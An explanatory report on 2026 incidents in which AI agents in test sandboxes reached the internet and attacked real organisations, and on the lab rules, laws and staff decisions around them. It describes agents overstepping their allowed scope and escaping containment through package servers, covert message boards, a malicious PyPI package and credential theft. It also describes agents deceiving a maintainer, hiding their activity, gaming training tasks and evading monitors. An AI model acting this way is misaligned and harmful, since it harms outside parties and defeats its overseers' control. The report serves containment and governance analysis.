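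Many high-risk tests can move as well, because their sandboxes need only ordinary processors. A lab can put the sandboxes in a separate cluster and account and leave the GPUs that run the model in the shared pool. One connection still carries the model's commands to the sandbox and the sandbox's replies back, and the program at the shared pool's end of it needs the same care as any other shared service.

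## Test environments run by outside firms or given live internet access

A lab can move a risky test further from its own systems by having another firm run it on separate machines. In 2026, Claude models attacked real organisations from test environments of this kind. In July, agents that UK AISI had deliberately connected to the internet tried to deceive real people. None of these agents had to break out of a sandbox, because each already had open internet access.

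### What each convenience offers

Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a secret string on another machine. It has added many tests since, and outside firms build and help run some of them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these firms offer more varied scenarios than the company could build alone and can assess its models independently. The arrangement also helped with containment, because the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data.

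When an outside firm runs the test environment, the lab depends on network settings that the firm controls, and more people can access the lab's unreleased models. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group. They reportedly got in using the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

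Some tests also need live internet access. A test of web research needs web pages, and an agent in a hacking test may need to download tools. UK AISI adds that a capable human attacker would have the internet, so testers who want to know the most a model can do should allow it. Live access is also convenient. Anthropic says the public web-search benchmarks that developers use to compare models run on the live internet by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

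### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, in six of 141,006 runs. All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, a security firm. According to the prompts, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Neither company knew this until the review.

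Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Models with internet access probably attack real targets more often than that, because most of Anthropic's hacking tests were actually offline.

In the incident with the most serious impact, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real company's web address. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. The model extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised the system as real in all four runs, but this never led it to stop.

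In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told the fictional company's programmers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name so that the company's computers would install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account. To get one, it tried to obtain a phone number, and then money to pay for the number, before finding a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly by treating the computer's date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

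The package was on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to the model, which used them to get into the company's database. Waiting periods for new releases depend on scanners like this one to find malware. A scanner has to run dangerous code, so it should not have credentials that give access to anything else.

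In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it identified the machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to the test.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It could initially reach only two of those organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. Irregular began its own investigation, and METR later agreed to carry out an independent one.

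In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found more transcripts from tests with internet access, which its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. The same partner had built that test. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no other cases as serious.

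Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they reached was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate prompt might therefore not have prevented this. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

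### Deliberate internet access at UK AISI

UK AISI ran a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems, and gave them internet access so they could download tools. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as testers often do to measure a model's full ability.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, across 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and did so. As at OpenAI, agents passed information between runs through a service that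 many of them could write to, but this one was public.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and created fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in them depended on human vigilance.

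On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. No agent tried to escape its virtual machine, but the people at risk were outside it, which shows the limits of a sandbox that protects only the tester's systems.

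UK AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other tests. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The activity began four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

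### Ordinary websites

The incidents so far came from hacking tests, where a model's task is to attack something. Claude also caused trouble while browsing, and on 9 October Anthropic described several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

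In one test, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, so it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish the calculation. In another, Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file behind a local government's property map and used them to get data that normally costs money. An unreleased model was supposed to work on a practice version of a government form but submitted the real one, either because the practice version did not load or because the model had mistakenly closed it. Models also used link-shortening services to get around length limits on their web-fetching tool.

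In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task on 18 July was to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

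The police system marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

These cases did little damage, but they happened in work that nobody had treated as dangerous. Until October, Anthropic cut off live internet access only for hacking tests and some other high-risk ones, so the restriction would not have covered a small model with a harmless task. Anthropic has now suspended live access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also dropped some public benchmarks and moved others offline. When it tried its new blocking measures on the reported cases, they stopped every one.

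### A test server open to anyone

A test environment can also endanger other people when it accepts connections from the internet. OpenAI's agents, for example, used an open test server on Modal against Hugging Face. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, a Modal customer had built the application to compile and run code sent by anyone, and had put it online without requiring a login. The agents therefore did not need to break in.

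Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the application was tied to CyberGym, the project behind the *ExploitGym* test that the agents were taking. Modal declined to comment. If the source is right, the agents used their own test's infrastructure to look for the test's answers.

Modal recommends that anything facing the public internet have a login, a list of permitted callers and outbound access limited to what the application needs. A login would probably have kept the agents out, at least until they found a credential for it. Limiting outbound access would have been a good second barrier, because a server that only compiles and tests code has little reason to contact Hugging Face.

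### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

Anthropic had been hardening its own clusters since April, but it admits this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. After the incidents, it paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Its rules for organisations that test such models with reduced safeguards include the closed sandbox it has called for since August. The table compares these rules with the incidents described above and OpenAI's July escape.

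| Rule | Failures it would probably have prevented | Where it would have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Allow no connection except to the model's API | All the Irregular incidents and the one at UK AISI | Tests that need the web |
| Verify the sandbox settings before every evaluation | The Irregular incidents, where nobody had noticed the open connection | UK AISI, which had opened the connection on purpose |
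| Have the model try to escape under close supervision, and fix what it finds | Possibly OpenAI's escape through its package server | UK AISI, where agents had no need to escape |
| Confirm that each task has a solution | Some attacks by models that could not reach their target or thought no permitted solution existed | UK AISI runs in which the agent had what it needed |
| State the permitted targets and actions as instructions | Probably the four Opus 4.7 runs | Models that disregard or misread instructions |
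| Monitor each run live and stop it if it leaves its scope | Most of the damage at Irregular and UK AISI | Cases where the monitor accepts the model's own account |

Checking the settings takes little effort, and Irregular's mistake was not unusual. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The escape trial could find the same mistakes, since a model trying to escape would soon notice an open connection. Anthropic wants testers to run this trial without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

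The rule that tasks must be solvable removes broken tests but not hard ones. A hacking test has to include tasks near or beyond the limit of a model's ability, and a stuck model may look for other routes even when a solution exists. Most of the activity on the message board at OpenAI came from agents stuck on hard tasks.

Testers used to write "You do not have internet access", which was false in the Irregular tests. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet", which applies whether or not the connection is open. The evidence that written limits work is mixed. When researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But in one test, Haiku 4.5 submitted a form several times despite an instruction to stop before the final step, because it expected another confirmation page.

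Live monitoring is probably the most useful addition to a closed network. The runs in the Irregular incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a monitor would have had plenty of time to act. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. When Anthropic tested it on the Irregular incidents, it reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Network records are less open to this error, because a connection to PyPI from a test that should be offline breaks the rules whatever the model has written about it.

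The rules apply to hacking tests, so they would not have covered the false police tip. Anthropic plans to extend them beyond evaluations.

### What tests without internet access miss

The main objection to testing a model without internet access is that the model can look less dangerous than it is. A government institute wants to know what a determined attacker could do with the model, and attackers have internet access. If a closed test underrates the model, its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

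How much a closed test misses depends on the ability being tested. To break into a given target, an agent mainly needs tools and documentation, which testers can install beforehand. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but a prebuilt image would largely have met that need. A closed test would still lose some realism, because a real attacker can look up a flaw published last week or find an unexpected tool partway through an attack.

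Web research is a harder case because searching is the ability under test, but the live web also gives misleading test results. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of how well models find obscure information online. The answers had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and in some cases Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A score obtained this way overstates the model's skill at research. OpenAI's agents were also looking for answers when they attacked Hugging Face, and some of UK AISI's agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

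A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI built for training, avoids some of these problems. Every model gets the same pages, which makes comparisons fairer, and testers can remove leaked answers. But the copy will lack pages that nobody saved, and interactive sites are difficult to reproduce. If a copy fails while the real site is still accessible, a model may switch to the real site, as happened with the government form.

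The objection is strongest for tests of how a model treats real people and systems. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These results don't show how they would act if they believed their targets were real, and testing them on strangers to find out would be indefensible. Developers will have to learn this mostly from records of real use.

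When testing skills, testers can measure how much internet access changes the scores. They could run the whole test offline, then repeat a small sample with access to a short list of sites while a person watches. If the scores are close, the remaining runs don't need the internet. If they differ a lot, the testers have a specific reason to allow access and an idea of which sites matter. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's rules also allow exceptions, but for unreleased models it will first work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

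## The risks labs had stated and the security their rules required

Anthropic published its rules for outside testers only after its models had attacked real organisations. But leading labs had already promised, in documents going back to 2023, to take particular precautions once a model became dangerous enough. They wrote these documents mainly to guard against theft of a model's weights and public access to a dangerous model. A model breaking out of a test is neither of these, so whether the rules covered the events of July 2026 depends on a few clauses.

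### What OpenAI's High rating required

Before July, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

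The framework is meant to prevent harm on a huge scale, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach of Hugging Face did far less harm than that, but a High rating triggers three protections whether or not anything has gone wrong.

| Protection | When it applies | What it could do about an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | While OpenAI develops the model | Isolate workloads and networks, though OpenAI describes the controls mainly as a defence against people |
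| Safeguards against misuse | Before outside release | Nothing, because they restrict customers |
| Safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions | Before "large-scale internal deployment" | Limit internet access, credentials and stored data, if a test counts as deployment |

The framework's security controls include network segmentation, workload isolation and least privilege, all of which help contain a model. But OpenAI ties least privilege to employees' job functions and aims its threat models at "frontier AI model access or misuse". As a critic noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, most of the listed controls are general principles. A package credential shared by many workloads is hard to call least privilege, yet the framework contains no test that OpenAI's research environment would clearly have failed.

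The misalignment safeguards relate much more closely to what went wrong. OpenAI's examples include "limiting internet access and other tool access" and "limiting credentials". However, OpenAI calls the list illustrative and can meet the requirement in other ways, such as by showing that the model cannot act autonomously.

In April 2025, OpenAI also warned about models that "could bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards constraining model activity, such as sandboxing or monitoring services". It expected this to matter when a model had both hacking skill and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. But it required the corresponding safeguards only for large-scale internal deployment, and labs normally test a model's capabilities before that stage.

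The framework also makes testing riskier. To find out what an attacker could get from a model, OpenAI has to test a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best available tools. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but the framework's most serious gap is that OpenAI did not specify how strong the sandbox for such a test must be.

### A narrower reading in February 2026

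In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. In *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the system card (a safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI called its framework's wording on misalignment safeguards ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only when High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI saw no evidence that the model had such autonomy, but it had no robust way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. It was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but it reviewed activity only afterwards, which it said would not have been adequate if the safeguards had applied.

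The Midas Project, a group that tracks labs' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The framework's text partly supports each side. The table of required safeguards doesn't mention autonomy in its entry for High models, but the description of the risk beside it does. OpenAI could have clarified the rule beforehand, but it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour in the same document that announced the release. In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project describes an industry-wide pattern in which labs seem to set aside commitments that conflict with a release.

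OpenAI used the same reasoning for its next model in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, citing the limited ability of similar models to stay on course over long tasks. That argument was much weaker by July. OpenAI reported on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after failures that its evaluations had missed.

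OpenAI tells partner governments that its security measures "scale with the capabilities of our models". The system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 describe the security controls in almost identical words, though OpenAI may well have strengthened them between February and July. According to each card, the controls are meant to keep adversaries from taking intellectual property, including customer data and model weights.

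### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had already given Sol a High rating when, at the US government's request, it first offered Sol to a small group of partners. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the general release on 9 July, OpenAI wrote that its models had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Agents had begun the escape through the package server the day before, and they were inside Hugging Face's systems two days later.

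To rule out Critical, OpenAI had given Sol large amounts of computing power and asked it to attack widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, sometimes for several days. Sol found promising flaws and pieces of attacks but never produced a complete working exploit. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

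The system card also included a sign of containment problems. When UK AISI gave Sol an impossible task, the model used non-sensitive credentials it had found to run code on an outside service, which set off a security alert at the institute. OpenAI reported this as evidence about cheating, not as a reason to tighten its own test environments.

After the July breach, several safety advocates argued that the models must already have reached the Critical threshold. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if such an attack did not cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain the threshold. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported a Critical rating but noted that the phrase "all severity levels" might require a deeper kind of exploit. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about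 the rating, but on 7 August it confirmed that it had assessed Sol as High.

The published definition allows that answer. The agents devised a new attack, and nobody had given them the goal of breaking into Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had left powerful credentials within easy reach, so it is debatable whether it was a hardened target. The agents also shared what they found, and OpenAI rates models, not groups of agents. Either way, a model rated below Critical took part in an escape and a serious breach, so waiting for a Critical rating before requiring strong containment is a mistake.

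Johnston also pointed out that OpenAI's February argument no longer held. The agents had operated on their own for days, so even under OpenAI's narrower reading, the misalignment safeguards should have applied to any large-scale internal use.

### Astra becomes the first Critical model

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model in development that was not involved in the July breach. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised to use isolated testing environments, restrict network and tool access, and monitor every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the White House it would delay Astra's release.

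OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While taking that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led tests, it also escaped from a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI released the model two days after confirming the rating, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

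The Critical rules do cover a model breaking out during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model, whether or not it plans to release the model, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The safeguards and controls must withstand both attackers and a misaligned model. In September OpenAI wrote that the risk of unauthorised actions by a model "applies to both internal development and external deployment". By then it had paused some of its training and had restarted its largest run, on 28 August, under new requirements.

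Some of the new requirements also apply to models below Critical. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs code written by a model, and it applies its strictest security to all hacking-related work, whichever model is involved. It also intends to make sure that taking over one workload or supporting service is no longer enough to reach the internet. What a workload does is a better trigger for security requirements than a capability rating, because OpenAI can apply it before anyone has finished measuring the model.

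OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It concentrated on staff's use of the company's best models and on its largest training runs, and OpenAI admits that it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Responders are expected to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

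OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the breach. If so, its customers' systems had better protection against Sol than its research environment did. Monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to try, which makes network limits more important.

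### What OpenAI's staff had said about sandboxes

On 1 July, a week before the agents got out, Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI gave a public talk on building sandboxes for agents. The Stack reported that Bhardwaj warned that models might try to help "in an overzealous fashion" and attempt to gain full control of the system.

Bhardwaj favoured microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines. Bhardwaj thought an agent could still break out of one, but with much more difficulty than from a container. In the talk, Bhardwaj put the security of sandboxes ahead of their speed, arguing that clever engineering can make up for slowness but "cannot hide security breaches".

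That priority was sound, but it applied to the barrier around the sandboxes, while OpenAI had deliberately connected the sandboxes to a package server. Jason Keirstead, who criticised that server, told The Stack that high-security tests normally use a data diode, a device that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A diode facing inwards would let a lab send packages into an environment while preventing workloads from sending requests out.

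### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the 2025 versions of its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assigned models to safety levels and required stronger security at higher ones. The stated goal of that security was to prevent the theft of model weights. Anthropic was still studying hacking ability and set no formal threshold for it. So a researcher would not have found instructions in the policy for isolating a hacking test.

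Anthropic had also pledged to pause training if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* reports that the company withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world would be less safe if one lab stopped while its rivals continued. Anthropic made its clearest commitments on containing tests in the practices it published in August, after its own models' attacks had come to light.

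Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for hacking ability. In the 2025 version, crossing a threshold calls for stronger protection of weights and a review of safeguards before release. Google also extended its reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. In doing so it recognised that a model can cause harm before release, though the reviews still would not have covered a hacking test of an unreleased model.

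All three labs had therefore written more precise rules about stolen weights and public release than about models escaping from tests. OpenAI came closest to covering escapes, and its rule for Critical models covers them explicitly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research institute, did much to shape the concern with theft. Its *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a lab should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand routine operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as leading states' intelligence agencies, and level 5 should withstand those organisations' highest-priority operations.

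The higher levels require far more isolation. To protect weights from the strongest attackers, Nevo and colleagues recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how much data can leave. They did not expect labs to achieve this quickly. A package server with its own internet access could not be part of a completely isolated network.

Strong security for a model's weights does not necessarily contain an agent, because the agent's commands run in a separate sandbox. If a lab locked down the machines that hold the weights and left the sandbox connected to the internet, the weights would be protected from theft, but the agent could still attack other people's systems. The sandbox needs its own isolation unless it is inside the same closed network as the weights.

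RAND's security levels remain a common reference. Google DeepMind has used them to describe how well it should protect weights, and the SL5 Task Force has worked on what meeting the top level would require. OpenAI's August requirements instead treat the model as a possible attacker. No scale for containing a model is as well known yet, so outsiders cannot easily compare labs' test environments.

### Laws and the White House accord

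The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

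| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Does it cover an escape from a test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Partly. The security rules deal mainly with theft and unauthorised access, but they also treat a model as a possible insider threat |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Partly. Frameworks must address models that evade oversight during internal use, but only where the risk is catastrophic |
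| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Partly. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Unclear until the minimum standards appear |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than OpenAI's own for severe harm, but the July breach fell well short of both. A lab could let agents break into several companies without causing damage on that scale. The duty to follow one's own framework may be a stronger legal tool because it makes a voluntary promise binding, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague promises. California has sued OpenAI over the July breach, and the case may clarify what the state can demand.

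OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these laws. It covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where they might get around oversight. Under insider threats, it states that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". OpenAI's research containers arguably met that description in July, because their direct connections were restricted and the agents left through an approved service. To prevent a repeat, a regulator would have to ask what each approved service can reach.

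The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is the newest set of commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors could start work before those standards exist, and until then they may have little besides the labs' own rules to check a test environment against.

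## Warnings and decisions at OpenAI, April to July 2026

In the seven weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff had at least three chances to notice that a test environment was failing and decide whether to stop the test. Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report covers both what people saw at the time and what investigators later found in the logs, and mixing the two makes the decisions look worse.

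The table separates them. "None reported" means that OpenAI mentions no sighting or decision, not that there was none.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw at the time | What they decided | What investigators found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | None reported | None reported | Agents wrote their first known file to Artifactory, the package server |
| 8–13 May | None reported | None reported | An agent with a blocked task tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, and others started a message board there |
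| 26 May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and some disallowed internet access | None reported | Agents had got online by two routes, Artifactory and the WebCache service |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing Artifactory | The test did not need to stop | Agents had become administrators of Artifactory the evening before |
| 5–6 July | Artifactory was down, and agents had administrator control of it | Rebuild the server and fix the known flaws | Agents had been sharing attack methods through the server |
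| 7 July | None reported | Resume hacking tests | The rebuilt server had other flaws that led to the internet |
| 8–13 July | None reported | None reported | Agents were online and attacked Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unidentified AI agent system | Ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected | The agents were OpenAI's own |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual requests by Artifactory's cloud roles | Stop the tests | Agents had taken over the cluster around Artifactory |

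### The first signs, in April and May

Nobody could reasonably have acted on the earliest signs, because a new file does not stand out on a server that stores files, and the failed attempt of 8 May was one strange run among a very large number.

The sighting on 26 May was different because people saw agents on the internet when the rules did not allow it. OpenAI does not name the team or say whether it told security staff. The route through Artifactory stayed open, and on 4 June agents used it to contact a public relay service. On 12 June they made the Artifactory server send a request to its own internal interface, which returned details of its software version. By 17 June agents were exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server.

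The delay also affected the models. While the message board and the internet route existed, OpenAI trained the research model that later drove the attack. Part of this training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and so makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did along the way. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward.

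OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model. As training went on, agents probed systems outside their tasks more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the reinforcement of this behaviour in training probably made it easier for agents to come up with the idea of a message board during the July tests. A containment failure during training can therefore do more harm than the same failure in a single test, because closing the route does not undo what the model has learned from using it.

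### The alert on 27 June

The alert on 27 June was about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network addresses for services that respond. Intruders often begin this way. Responders linked the sweep to an *ExploitGym* run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

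OpenAI gives the advice but not the reasons for it. Possible reasons are that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, that the sweep took place inside the research environment, and that nobody had connected it to harm outside. But the responders had already found agents attacking the package server and cooperating with each other, which an *ExploitGym* task does not call for.

They evidently did not look closely at Artifactory itself. A list of its administrators would probably have shown the two accounts agents had created the evening before. Stopping the run might also have limited the damage, since the first confirmed case of agents running their own commands on the server was on 29 June. But that alone would not have been enough, because agents in other runs could have used the same accounts.

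According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board on 5 and 6 July, although responders had identified it about a week earlier. The company's plan for preventing a repeat suggests that the rules for escalation were unclear. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may decide to pause or end a run. It also notes that misbehaving agents do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An engineer who saw the June activity as a security matter could treat it as a test working as intended, while an alignment researcher might have been more worried that isolated agents were cooperating.

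### The repair on 5 and 6 July

The outage in early July prompted a closer look, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories, changed settings and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was online by 01:16 the next morning.

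The responders repaired the hacked server well. They worked out how the agents had gained control, closed that route and reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. Every measure helped, but within eight days agents had found a way around each of them.

| Repair | What it dealt with | What agents did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared credential from new workloads | The login that agents had turned into administrator rights | Obtained new tokens without logging in |
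| Block the vulnerable token routes | The flaw that agents had used on 26 June | Got online through other flaws on 8 July |
| Restrict the types of request that agents could send | Some known ways of misusing the server | Wrote messages in directory names from 8 July |
| Rebuild the server | The accounts and plugins that agents had added | Regained administrator rights on 13 July |

OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about but restored the arrangement that agents had been exploiting, in which workloads running hacking tests could reach Artifactory and Artifactory could reach the internet. Containment therefore depended on there being no other serious flaw that the models could find.

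The responders could have removed the connection for hacking tests alone without having to predict the next flaw. Other research could have gone back to using the package server while the hacking tests waited or ran with software installed beforehand. The responders may not have considered this, because a damaged server and a failed barrier need different repairs, and their leaders did not yet know how the agents had been using the server. The old messages were presumably in the storage that responders had kept, but reading through it would have taken longer than the rebuild.

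On 6 July, before the tests resumed, three attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. The failures were some evidence that the fixes worked. But agents probably made the attempts, and if so, this was another clue that they were still looking for a way out.

OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July and does not explain why it was ready. Agents opened an outside page at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on 9 July, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that the release date influenced the decision to resume testing.

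### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI reports no alert between that moment and 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about eleven and a half days later, although its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. A blocked connection is easy to ignore because the control has worked, but it can be the only warning before an agent tries another route. OpenAI's new design calls for alerts on attempts to get around network restrictions, whether or not they succeed.

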